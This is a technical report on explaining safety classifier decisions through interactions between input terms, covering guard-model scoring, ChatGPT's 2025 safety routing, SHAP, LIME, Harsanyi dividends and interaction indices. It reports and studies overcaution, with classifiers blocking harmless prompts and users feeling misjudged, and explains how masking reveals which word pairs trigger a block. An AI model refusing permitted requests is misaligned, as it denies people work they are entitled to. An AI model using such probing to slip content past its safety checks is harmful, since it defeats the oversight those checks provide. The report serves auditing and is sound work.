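# Explaining safety classifier decisions through interactions between input terms

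## Safety classifiers and the problem of explaining a block

A safety classifier is a model that scores text for harm. The text is usually a user's prompt to a chatbot or the chatbot's draft response. When the score passes a threshold, the system intervenes by refusing, withholding the response, or handing the conversation to a different model. The word "block" covers all of these interventions. A block on content that the provider's policy allows is a false positive.

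Explaining a block means finding which parts of the text raised the classifier's score. Sometimes one word is the likely cause. For example, XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that contain dangerous-sounding words, includes the question "How can I not bomb the test at school?" If a classifier blocks this question, "bomb" is the obvious word to check. A block is harder to explain when no single word looks suspicious and the score rises only because two ordinary words appear together.

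### From a score to a block

Many safety classifiers are guard models, which are language models trained for this task. Meta's Llama Guard is an early and widely copied example. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an input with four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, a list of forbidden categories in plain language, the conversation, and a description of the output format. The model then generates "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows nearly the same layout for Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter version that also accepts images and has fourteen default categories, including self-harm. Since the categories are part of the input, an operator can replace them with its own policy without retraining the model.

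The score comes from a step before the word appears. A language model assigns a number, called a logit, to every token (word or word fragment) that could come next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual way to turn two of these numbers into a probability. With *u* for the logit of "unsafe" and *s* for the logit of "safe":

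p(unsafe) = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*s*))

The odds of "unsafe" against "safe" are then exp(*u* − *s*), so only the gap between the two logits matters. For example, a gap of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.73 for "unsafe". A threshold of 0.5 blocks every prompt for which "unsafe" has the higher logit. In Microsoft Azure's model card for *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the operator likewise applies a threshold to the first token's probability.

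The operator chooses the threshold, and a lower one catches more harmful prompts but also blocks more harmless ones. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), on a small classifier for prompts in Bangla, sets the refusal threshold at 0.43 to balance the two kinds of error and offers 0.35 for operators who want to miss fewer harmful prompts. At a threshold of 0.25, one classifier in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) flagged 5.4% of benign prompts. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 18 guard models and found that the ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 had far higher false positive rates than miss rates, while Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard had higher miss rates than false positive rates. Even PolyGuard-8B, whose errors were well balanced, blocked 9.11% of safe prompts and let through 9.58% of unsafe ones.

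Many false positives probably score well above the blocking threshold. In a test by Liu and colleagues, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90 to 100% confidence, more than their accuracy justified. Those models are now old, but *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same overconfidence in the guard models it examines, even where the pattern behind it was spurious. If a harmless prompt scores 0.99, a small change to the threshold will not unblock it, and somebody has to find out what produced the score.

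### OpenAI's routing of emotional conversations

A dispute over ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025 brought this problem to ordinary users. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which its system detects "signs of acute distress", to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through the context before it answers. The switch would happen whichever model the user had chosen.

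On 28 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that tests had begun. He described the trigger more broadly, as "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He also said that the router worked message by message, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, from 3 October sensitive messages from people using a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting would go to an updated GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) repeats that account. None of these documents gives the router's score, its threshold or a list of trigger words.

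Users tried to work out the triggers themselves. In the fullest attempt, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT and found technical data naming "gpt-5-chat-safety" as the model that had answered some of them. Lex concluded that any emotional or persona-related content triggers the switch. The Decoder, a trade news site, reported the analysis as Lex's, separately from what Turley had confirmed.

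Lex's best evidence is a pair of messages. "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with the chosen model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. Nexus is Lex's name for the chatbot's persona. The second message added both praise and the name, so either could have caused the switch alone, or the switch may have required both. The messages also came at different points in a conversation, and OpenAI had said that its router chose models based on conversation context. To separate the cues, Lex would have had to send two more messages at the same point, one with only the praise and one with only the name. Lex also sorted by intent only the messages that the router had switched, so it is unclear how many emotional messages were not switched. OpenAI's announcement establishes that some routing took place, but which words triggered it remains a user's conjecture.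 No one can now repeat the comparison in ChatGPT as it was then, because OpenAI retired GPT-4o and GPT-5 from the product in February 2026.

Some false positives are unavoidable in such a system because the conversations it looks for are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, and acknowledges in a footnote that to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations "we have to tolerate some false positives". OpenAI was describing how it measures such conversations and did not mention the router, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector of rare events. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a classifier catches 90% of the messages it should and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million messages, 100 are of the rare kind. The classifier flags 90 of those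 and 9,999 others, so more than 99% of its flags are wrong.

How much a mistaken flag matters depends on what follows it. Getting a single answer from another capable model is milder than being refused, and failing to flag a conversation may leave a crisis unnoticed. But *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for mental health support, reports frustration, insult and a sense of surveillance among users who felt that the system had mistaken their intent for a risk. One of them had been thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when a message appeared explaining that the chatbot could not break curses. This user wanted the chatbot to ask what a person means before it refuses. OpenAI has since set the goal of picking up warning signs "without overreacting in ordinary conversations" in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026),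 which does not mention routing.

Blocks of this sort also occur outside OpenAI and on subjects that aren't emotional. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and that a blocked request may go to an Opus model instead. Anthropic acknowledges false positives there, and it updated its biology classifier in August 2026. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so words the user never typed may cause a block.

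### A rule made of two harmless words

Suppose that a classifier meant to detect acute distress blocks both of these prompts:

- My girlfriend is upset that I forgot her birthday.
- My husband is furious that I burned the lasagne.

Nobody in these prompts is in danger. The prompts all contain a word for a close relationship and a word for a negative emotion, and the classifier may have learned to react to that pairing. The rest of this report uses this hypothesis, "relationship word plus negative emotion", as its running example. No published audit documents such a rule in any deployed classifier, and the user reports about ChatGPT do not establish one.

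The hypothesis is plausible, though. People in real distress often write about partners and about feeling bad, so the pairing could be common among the training examples labelled as crises even if it isn't what makes them crises. Such examples can also be scarce. The data Inan and colleagues collected for the first Llama Guard held 7,228 safe prompts and only 89 in the suicide and self-harm category. With so few examples, a classifier can easily learn to treat wording that happens to recur in them as a sign of the category.

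Lek and colleagues trace the weakness to the way developers train guard models. The models are trained to produce a single verdict, so they can rely on any feature that separates safe from unsafe training examples, whether or not it relates to harm. To illustrate this, Lek and colleagues revealed an XSTest prompt about somebody's credit card details to several guard models piece by piece, from left to right, and recorded the probability of "unsafe" after each piece. The phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdict, and moving it within the sentence could reverse the decision. The example shows a phrase overriding its context, but three variants of one prompt illustrate the problem more than they measure it, and Lek and colleagues were promoting a rival design.

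A conjunctive rule is a pattern in which the classifier responds much more strongly to two or more features together than to each alone. A spurious rule is a pattern the classifier relies on even though it does not indicate content the policy forbids. Many conjunctive rules are sound. A request for someone's home address and an angry remark about that person may each be innocent, but a message containing both deserves caution. OpenAI makes the same point about requests that look ordinary until they are read alongside earlier signs of distress. A spurious rule may need only one word, as when a classifier blocks "how to kill a Python process?", an XSTest prompt that *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) cites. The rule in the running example would be both conjunctive and spurious.

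Standard tests could easily miss false positives caused by pairs of inoffensive words, such as "girlfriend" and "upset". XSTest, for example, is built around words that people associate with harm. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.00% on XSTest for a new guard model. That is a good result for words like "bomb" and "kill", but it provides almost no evidence about pairs of inoffensive words.

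Few guard models output explanations for their decisions. Of the 18 that Wu and colleagues compared, only Octopus, GPTSafeGuard and YuFeng-XGuard did. The researchers checked whether those explanations picked out the passages that annotators (three large language models, with human experts as backup) had marked as evidence. On prompts, the best overlap score was 11.68%. Even perfect overlap would show only agreement with the annotators, who could not see what moved the guard model's score. Finding that out requires changing the prompt and measuring how the guard model's score changes.

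### Masking, SHAP and LIME

A term is a piece of the input whose influence we want to measure. It can be a token, a word, a phrase or a whole sentence. In the birthday prompt, the interesting terms are "girlfriend" and "upset". Masking a term means deleting it or replacing it with a neutral filler to see how the classifier's score changes. This can produce ungrammatical sentences, such as "My is upset that I forgot her birthday", and the classifier's scores on them may not reflect how it treats ordinary text.

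The value function gives the classifier's score for each combination of terms left in the prompt. With two terms, it has four values: both present, only "girlfriend", only "upset", and neither. Each further term doubles the number, so ten terms give 1,024 versions of the prompt and fifty give more than a quadrillion. Defining the value function also requires choosing a scale, such as probability or log-odds (the gap *u* − *s*). An increase of 2 in the log-odds can raise the probability from 0.27 to 0.73, or only from 0.982 to 0.998 when the classifier is already nearly certain. On the probability scale, a strong influence can therefore look negligible if the guard model is overconfident.

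Most familiar explanation methods reduce the value function to a single-term attribution, which gives each term one number. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) adapts a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts with every term masked, restores the terms one at a time, and records how much the score rises or falls with each. The change depends on which terms are already there, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders. The resulting numbers add up to the difference between the score of the full prompt and the score of the fully masked one. A long prompt has far too many orders to go through, so practical versions of SHAP estimate the averages from a sample.

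LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) generates many randomly masked versions of the prompt, records the classifier's score on each, and fits a weighted sum to those scores, with one weight per term. Versions that keep more of the original prompt count for more in the fit. A simple function fitted to the scores on masked prompts and used as the explanation is called a surrogate. A large positive weight on "upset" means that the sampled versions containing "upset" tended to score higher.

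Neither method shows whether a word affects the score on its own or only when paired with another word. The following example uses invented scores for two classifiers, each with a threshold of 0.50, and keeps the rest of the birthday prompt unchanged.

| Terms left in the prompt | Pair-only classifier | Additive classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "girlfriend" | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| "upset" | 0.10 | 0.40 |
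| Both | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The pair-only classifier follows a conjunctive rule, in which either word alone adds nothing and the two together add 0.60. In the additive classifier, each word adds 0.30 whether or not the other is present. SHAP averages each word's contribution over the two orders in which the words can be restored to the input. In the pair-only classifier, the first word restored adds nothing and the second adds 0.60, so each word averages 0.30. Each word gets the same attribution in the additive classifier, where it adds 0.30 in either order.

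LIME also gives the same weights, 0.30 and 0.30, if the fit counts all four versions equally. The surrogate matches the additive classifier exactly but misses every score of the pair-only classifier by 0.15, so a user who checks the fit would know that something is missing. A poor fit does not identify which pair is responsible, however, and a prompt with twenty terms contains 190 pairs.

The operator also cannot tell the two classifiers apart by what they block at a threshold of 0.50. Both allow each word alone and block the pair, so the fact that neither word triggers a block by itself fits either column of the table. The difference would appear if the operator lowered the threshold to 0.35. The additive classifier would then start blocking prompts that contain "girlfriend" but no negative emotion, while the pair-only classifier would still block only prompts that contain both words.

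## Measuring the interaction between terms

The pair-only classifier in the table above reacts only when both words appear. A real classifier would more likely react a little to each word alone and strongly to the two together. The next table shows the scores of such a classifier and a new additive classifier on the birthday prompt. The rest of the prompt stays the same, and the numbers here and in later toy examples are invented.

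| Terms left in the prompt | Conjunctive classifier | Additive classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "girlfriend" | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| "upset" | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the conjunctive classifier, "girlfriend" alone raises the score by 0.05 and "upset" alone raises it by 0.10. If these effects simply added up, the prompt with both words would score 0.20. It scores 0.90, and the surplus of 0.70 is the interaction between the two words. The four scores give it directly:

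interaction = both − "girlfriend" − "upset" + neither = 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.70

The formula adds the "neither" score back because each one-word score already includes it, so subtracting both removes it one time too many. For the additive classifier, the same formula gives 0.90 − 0.45 − 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.

The interaction is also the amount by which one word changes the effect of the other. Adding "girlfriend" raises the conjunctive classifier's score by 0.05 when "upset" is absent and by 0.75 when it is present, a difference of 0.70. The difference is the same if we compare the effect of adding "upset" with and without "girlfriend". A negative interaction would mean that the two words together add less to the score than the sum of their separate effects, as often happens with near-synonyms.

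The Shapley value of "girlfriend" is the average of 0.05 and 0.75, or 0.40. For "upset" it is the average of 0.10 and 0.80, or 0.45. The additive classifier gives the same two values, as in the earlier table. SHAP adds half of the conjunctive classifier's interaction, 0.35, to each word's own effect.

### Conjunctions in the score and in the decision

With a threshold of 0.6, both classifiers block the prompt only when both words are present. If we code a block as 1 and no block as 0, each column of the table becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, which gives an interaction of 1. Both classifiers therefore have a conjunction in their decisions, although only one has it in its score.

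In the additive classifier, the conjunction exists only because of where the operator set the threshold, and it disappears if the threshold drops below 0.50. An auditor who wants to know what the classifier has learned should therefore measure the score, while a user who wants to know how to get a prompt through cares about the decision.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) argues that importance weights can mislead people about a decision. It instead defines an explanation as a set of features for which changing the whole set changes the decision, but changing only part of it does not. On that definition, the blocked birthday prompt has two explanations, "girlfriend" and "upset", since masking either word lifts the block. Each explanation contains only one word, even though the block depends on both. If the classifier blocked on either word alone, there would be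 a single explanation containing both words, because the user would have to remove both to lift the block. The number of words in such an explanation therefore doesn't indicate the order of the interaction.

Single-term attributions also depend on which output they explain. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) computes Shapley values for simple two-feature models in log-odds, in probability and for the yes-or-no decision. The three sets sometimes disagreed about whether a feature pushed the output up or down, and about which feature mattered most. Part of the disagreement arises because the paper handles a missing feature by averaging over its possible values instead of putting in one fixed filler. But Shapley values can still depend on the output when the filler is fixed. In the toy example, they are 0.40 and 0.45 for the score but 0.50 and 0.50 for the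 decision.

### Probability and log-odds

Whether two words interact at all can depend on the scale of the score. Suppose that a guard model gives the birthday prompt these scores:

| Terms left in the prompt | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.02 |
| "girlfriend" | −1 | 0.27 |
| "upset" | −1 | 0.27 |
| Both | 2 | 0.88 |

On the log-odds scale, the interaction is 2 + 1 + 1 − 4 = 0. Each word adds 3, which multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 20, whether or not the other word is present. On the probability scale, the interaction is about 0.36, even though the model treats the words as separate pieces of evidence. This interaction comes from the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities. The curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so the first word added raises the probability by 0.25 and the second by 0.61.

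Converting log-odds to probabilities can also hide an interaction. If the rest of the prompt already looks alarming, the log-odds might be 3, 4, 4 and 9, which gives an interaction of 4. The corresponding probabilities range from 0.953 to 0.9999, and their interaction is only −0.01. This could happen often with guard models as overconfident as those Liu and colleagues tested.

The conjunctive classifier's interaction of 0.70 in the first example becomes about 3.2 when its scores are converted to log-odds. The additive classifier, which had no interaction in probability, now has one of about −0.5. As *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains, any interaction in which the effects never change direction can be removed by some order-preserving transformation. For instance, relabeling 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.90 as 0, 1, 2 and 3 makes the interaction 3 −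 1 − 2 + 0 = 0. Although that scale would be an unlikely choice for a guard model, a claim that words interact is incomplete unless it names a scale.

Reversals are the exception. Suppose "girlfriend" lowered the score from 0.05 to 0.02 on its own but raised it from 0.15 to 0.90 beside "upset". Switching to another order-preserving scale cannot turn a fall into a rise, so the two effects would differ on every such scale.

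Genetic data show how much the choice of scale can matter. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) looked for traits on which genes act differently in men and women. They found 188 statistically significant interactions between sex and genetic scores across 32 traits. About 23% disappeared when the trait was log-transformed, and 46% disappeared under some power transformation. The interaction for height was very strong in centimetres and disappeared in log-centimetres, while the one for testosterone largely remained. These percentages are not evidence about guard models, but one of the paper's simulations is relevant to them. In it, power transformations could not remove the interactions created by the inverse-logit curve, which turns log-odds into probabilities. Removing those interactions requires going back to the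 log-odds.

*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) measures a classifier's output in log-odds, and *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a language model's next token. A guard model's logits already supply this score. Log-odds are the better default for finding out what a guard model has learned, because an interaction that appears only in the probabilities probably comes from the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities. Probabilities are still useful to an operator who wants to know how far a prompt is from the decision threshold.

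### The Möbius transform

Real prompts have more than two terms, and the interaction between two of them can depend on the others. For example, a third term, "birthday", might change the conjunctive classifier's score only when "girlfriend" and "upset" are both present, lowering it from 0.90 to 0.66. The score is still above the threshold of 0.6. The pair's interaction is 0.70 with "birthday" masked, but only 0.66 − 0.10 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.46 with "birthday" present.

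Both numbers are discrete derivatives. For a set of terms *S*, and a context *T* of other terms left in the prompt, the discrete derivative is

Δ*S* *v*(*T*) = the sum, over every subset *L* of *S*, of (−1)^(|*S*| − |*L*|) × *v*(*T* ∪ *L*)

Here *v* is the value function and the bars denote the number of terms in a set. The formula takes the score for each subset of *S*, with the context fixed, and adds it if an even number of the terms in *S* are missing or subtracts it if an odd number are. For two terms, this is the earlier sum of four scores. For three, it is a sum of eight scores, which in the example equals 0.46 − 0.70 = −0.24. This is the amount by which "birthday" changes the interaction of the pair.

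The Möbius transform takes the discrete derivative of every possible set of terms in an empty context, with everything outside the set masked. Game theorists know the resulting numbers as Harsanyi dividends. They are easiest to understand as leftovers. The dividend of the empty set is the score with every term masked. The dividend of any other set is its score minus the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it:

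| Set | Score with only this set left | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "girlfriend" | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "upset" | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| "birthday" | 0.05 | 0 |
| "girlfriend", "upset" | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| "girlfriend", "birthday" | 0.10 | 0 |
| "upset", "birthday" | 0.15 | 0 |
| All three | 0.66 | −0.24 |

The score of any masked version is the sum of the dividends of all the sets it still contains. For the full prompt, this is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.70 − 0.24 = 0.66. The sum always equals the score because the last dividend is defined as the score minus the other dividends.

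With the alternating formula, too, the dividends of all the sets inside a masked version add up to that version's score. When each dividend is written as a sum of scores with alternating signs, the score of every smaller version appears equally often with a plus and with a minus, so it cancels and only the score of the version itself is left. Ren and colleagues prove this for all 2ⁿ masked versions of an input with *n* terms. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, add that the Harsanyi dividend is the only measure of "all of these terms together" with this property.

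SHAP splits the dividend of each set equally among its terms, so a term's Shapley value is its own dividend plus its share from every larger set it belongs to. "Girlfriend" gets its own 0.05, half of a pair's 0.70 and a third of the three-term set's −0.24, for a total of 0.32. By the same rule, "upset" gets 0.37 and "birthday" gets −0.08.

Exact reconstruction is guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the explanation is true. The transform turns eight scores into eight dividends and would do so just as exactly for eight random numbers. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) raise the objection that the dividends, which their own group's method produces, might be only a mathematical rewriting of the output. They argue that dividends describe something the network has learned if few of them are large, if the same sets recur across inputs and across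 separately trained networks, and if a given set consistently moves the output towards the same category. They found such patterns in most of their experiments on tables, images and three-dimensional shapes, but they also describe extreme cases in which a network learned none that transferred.

Dividends of large sets are also sensitive to errors in the scores. The dividend of ten terms adds and subtracts 1,024 scores. If each score had an independent random error of about 0.01, the error in the dividend would be about 0.32. Ordinary guard models may give the same text the same score each time, but odd scores on ungrammatical masked text can distort the dividend similarly. A pair's dividend is computed from versions of the prompt that keep at most those two words, and the classifier was probably trained on little text of that kind.

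### Four interaction indices

An interaction index condenses these numbers into a shorter list, usually one number for each term and one for each pair. Defining an index requires choosing how to average a pair's interaction over different contexts and how to handle interactions among three or more terms.

The Shapley interaction index averages the discrete derivative over every context, giving each context size the same total weight. The one context with none of the other terms counts as much as all the contexts with five of them combined. For a pair in a prompt of *n* terms, a context of *t* other terms has the weight *t*! (*n* − *t* − 2)! / (*n* − 1)!. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight, 1/2^(*n* − 2), so in a long prompt the contexts with about half of the other terms dominate the average because there are far more of them. For "girlfriend" and "upset" there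 are only two contexts, with and without "birthday", so both indices equal the mean of 0.70 and 0.46, which is 0.58. Both indices remain in use. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) builds a new estimator for this family of averages.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, proposed a measure that depends on the largest order of interaction the explanation will report. If that is two, a single term's score is its effect in an otherwise empty prompt. A pair's score is its interaction averaged over random orderings of the terms, with the terms that come before both members of the pair as context. Few terms come before both, so small contexts get more weight. The score for "girlfriend" and "upset" is two thirds of 0.70 plus one third of 0.46, or 0.62.

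*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead chooses the single-term and pair numbers whose sums best predict the classifier's scores on all the masked versions. This is a surrogate in LIME's sense, with a number for each pair as well as each term. It must match the classifier's scores exactly on the full prompt and the fully masked one. On the other versions, it minimises the squared error, using the weights that would produce ordinary Shapley values if the surrogate had no pairs. The pair in the birthday prompt again gets 0.58.

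#### The axioms behind them

Mathematicians usually choose between such measures by writing down requirements, or axioms, and checking which measure meets them all. Four requirements carry over from the Shapley value:

- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its index values are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: terms that affect the score in exactly the same way get the same numbers.
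- Dummy: a term that never interacts with anything gets no interactions.
- Efficiency: all the reported numbers add up to the difference between the full prompt's score and the fully masked one's.

For single terms, the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies these four axioms. For pairs of terms, many indices satisfy all four, so choosing between them requires an additional criterion.

The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices rest on a recursive axiom, which defines the interaction of a pair as the value of one term when the other is always present, minus its value when the other is always absent. The single-term values therefore determine all higher-order interactions. The Shapley interaction index does not satisfy efficiency, because the single-term Shapley values already add up to the whole difference in score and the pair interactions are added to that sum. The Banzhaf index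 does not satisfy efficiency even for single terms. It instead requires that two terms merged into one get the sum of their separate values. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) reports a common criticism of the recursive axiom, that its main purpose is to make the answer unique.

Dhamdhere and colleagues keep efficiency and replace the recursive axiom with one about pure conjunctions. If pairs are the largest sets reported, a rule that needs three words may affect the values for pairs but must not affect those for single words. Tsai and colleagues find this axiom hardly more natural than the recursive one. They require only that the index be the best fit for some set of weights, and show that exactly one index satisfies both this requirement and the four standard axioms.

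#### A rule that needs three words

The indices give different values for a classifier that scores 1 when three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. Here each index describes a three-word rule using only single words and pairs. The last column makes the same comparison for a rule that requires four words.

| Index | Each word, three-word rule | Each pair, three-word rule | Each pair, four-word rule |
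|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order two | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Faith-Shap, order two | −1/6 | 1/2 | 3/10 |

Three of the indices agree on 1/2 for each pair in the three-word rule only because each pair has just two contexts, which they weight equally. With four words, they disagree. For the three-word rule, Shapley-Taylor divides the total score of 1 among the three pairs, while under the Shapley interaction index the pairs alone add up to 1.5. Dhamdhere and colleagues regard this inflation as a defect, and it gets worse as the rule gets longer.

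Faith-Shap gives each word −1/6, even though none of the three words ever lowers the score, to correct for the pair terms. With 1/2 for each pair and nothing for single words, the surrogate would predict 0.5 for a version containing two of the words, where the true score is 0, and 1.5 for the full prompt, where it is 1. Subtracting 1/6 for each word brings the full prompt to exactly 1, but leaves predictions 1/6 too low for one word and 1/6 too high for two. The Shapley-Taylor values, used as a surrogate, are right for one word but predict 1/3 for two. The total squared error is 1/6 for Faith-Shap and 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor.

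This reflects a disagreement about what a single-term number is for. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a function that adds 1 for each of three features and a bonus *c* when all three are present. They object that main effects derived from the Shapley interaction index turn negative when *c* is large, although each feature adds 1 by itself. (By their definition the main effect is 1 − *c*/6; the paper prints 1 − *c*/3.) Faith-Shap also gives 1 − *c*/6. A negative value is wrong as a measure of what a word does by itself, but it is not a problem when the whole list is used to predict scores. The objection has some force for an audit report that non-specialists will read, because they may conclude from a negative number beside "girlfriend" that the word makes a prompt look safer.

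Tsai and colleagues give a counterexample to Shapley-Taylor in which eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, and every pair loses 0.1 through friction. The interaction score for a pair should be roughly −0.1, and Faith-Shap gives −0.091. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because nobody achieves anything alone, and so must divide the whole payoff of 5.5 among the 55 pairs. Each pair gets +0.1, which makes friction look like cooperation. This is a serious weakness for text, because the single-term scores depend entirely on prompts reduced to one term.

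Another awkward case is a rule that outputs 1 when at least two of three cues are present, say "girlfriend", "upset" and "tonight". The interaction of a pair is 1 when the third cue is absent and −1 when it is present, so the Shapley interaction index averages to 0 for every pair. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this a flaw in the index, and Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 instead. Faith-Shap also gives each pair 0, but it gives each word 1/3. This is defensible, because Faith-Shap has recovered the additive score behind the decisions: a classifier that only counted cues and blocked at two would make exactly the same ones. The dividends show the rule in full, with 1 for each pair and −2 for all three together.

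If the classifier has no interactions beyond pairs, all four indices give a pair the same value. A large gap between the indices is therefore a sign of an interaction among three or more terms, and an auditor should check the dividends of larger sets before describing the rule as pairwise.

Pairwise interaction scores can pick up recognisable language patterns. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested their index on a hundred examples from a small network that rates film reviews. In "won't be disappointed", the interaction between the negation and "disappointed" accounted for 78% of the total change in the score. In another review, "crisp" interacted strongly with the "A" in front of it, although "A" had almost no effect alone. They think the network gives extra weight to praise at the very start of a review. An audit would look for cases like this, where a harmless word matters only in combination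 with others. The researchers chose these examples because they were interesting, so they don't show how often the index finds interactions a person can interpret.

### AND and OR interactions

So far an interaction has meant that several terms must all be present, but classifiers also follow rules in which any one of several terms is enough. Suppose the prompt "My husband is upset and furious that I burned the lasagne" scores 0.10 without "upset" and "furious", and 0.80 with either or both. The interaction is 0.80 − 0.80 − 0.80 + 0.10 = −0.70. Each word's own dividend is 0.70, and the pair's negative dividend corrects for counting the same increase twice.

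Such a rule is easy to miss. Masking either "upset" or "furious" changes nothing while the other remains, so a test that removes one word at a time would show no effect for either. A negative interaction doesn't prove that such a rule exists, because one word may soften the effect of another, as "birthday" did earlier, or the score may have reached the top of the probability curve, where it flattens.

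To describe these rules more directly, Li and Zhang's technical note defines an OR interaction, which contributes its effect when at least one of its terms is present. The ordinary kind is then an AND interaction. With *N* for all the terms in the prompt, the OR interaction of a set *S* is

OR(*S*) = −1 × the sum, over every subset *L* of *S*, of (−1)^(|*S*| − |*L*|) × *v*(*N* without *L*)

This version runs the Möbius sum in the other direction, starting from the full prompt and removing terms, whereas the AND version starts with no terms and adds them. It gives −(0.10 − 0.80 − 0.80 + 0.80) = 0.70 for "upset" and "furious" together and 0 for each word alone, so one nonzero entry replaces the three in the AND version.

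AND effects alone or OR effects alone can reproduce every masked score, so the scores do not determine which to use. Li and Zhang split the value function into two parts, explain one with ANDs and the other with ORs, and choose the split that minimizes the sum of the absolute effects. For the lasagne prompt, this sum is 0.70 for the OR description and 2.10 for the AND description, so the OR description is chosen. For a pure conjunction, the AND description has the smaller sum. Whether a finding is labelled "AND" or "OR" therefore depends partly on a preference for short descriptions, which is sensible but is not a measured property of the classifier.

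The rule in the running example combines AND and OR, since it requires a relationship word and any one of many emotion words. When a prompt contains "husband", "upset" and "furious", a classifier that follows this rule perfectly produces three entries in either form. In AND form, they are "husband" with "upset", "husband" with "furious", and a negative entry for all three words. In OR form, they are "husband", "upset or furious", and a negative entry for any of the three words. An auditor who suspects such a rule can mask the two emotion words together as one term, which leaves a single interaction between "husband" and negative emotion.

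Researchers already apply these methods to language models like those that guard models are built on. Lou and colleagues explain the log-odds of a particular next token, and a guard model gives its verdict as such a token. In one of their examples, the words "strong" and "spatial" together raise the log-odds of "variation" by 0.87, while the presence of "fly" or "airspace" lowers the log-odds of "rules" by 0.53. They report between 50 and 150 interactions for each prompt, which is far fewer than the number of possible sets of terms but still more than most people would want to read.

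*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), a study of legal judgments, comes closest to an audit for spurious rules. It tests four language models, two of them trained for legal work, on naming the offence in short criminal cases. In one case, Andy chases and bites a man, injuring him slightly, and Bob then hits the man with a shovel and kills him. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers sorted the phrases for each defendant. For Andy, "chased" is relevant, "morning" is irrelevant, and "with a shovel" is forbidden because it describes what Bob did. The models correctly answered assault for Andy, but that answer rested partly on interactions involving Bob's actions. Over half of the interactions in the study had no sound justification. The study was designed to illustrate flaws, with no claim that its cases are representative, so this proportion may not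 hold elsewhere.

The same sorting would work for a safety policy, with experts marking which phrases in a prompt bear on acute distress. But the legal study's scoring rule would need to be made stricter first. Under that rule, an AND interaction counts as reliable if its set contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones, so "chased" together with "morning" passes. In a distress classifier, "upset" together with "girlfriend" would also pass if the experts had marked "upset" as relevant and "girlfriend" as irrelevant rather than forbidden, even though the audit is meant to catch that pair.

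## Gradient-based and phrase-based methods

Computing every dividend of a prompt with twenty terms requires more than a million masked versions of the prompt. Several methods avoid most of that work by making assumptions about where interactions occur. Integrated Hessians follows a single path from an empty input to the prompt, Archipelago tests each pair of terms in only two contexts, and sampling and occlusion is limited to unbroken phrases. All three date from 2019 or 2020. The original experiments used text classifiers much smaller than today's guard models, so the test results below are not evidence about current systems.

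### Integrated Hessians

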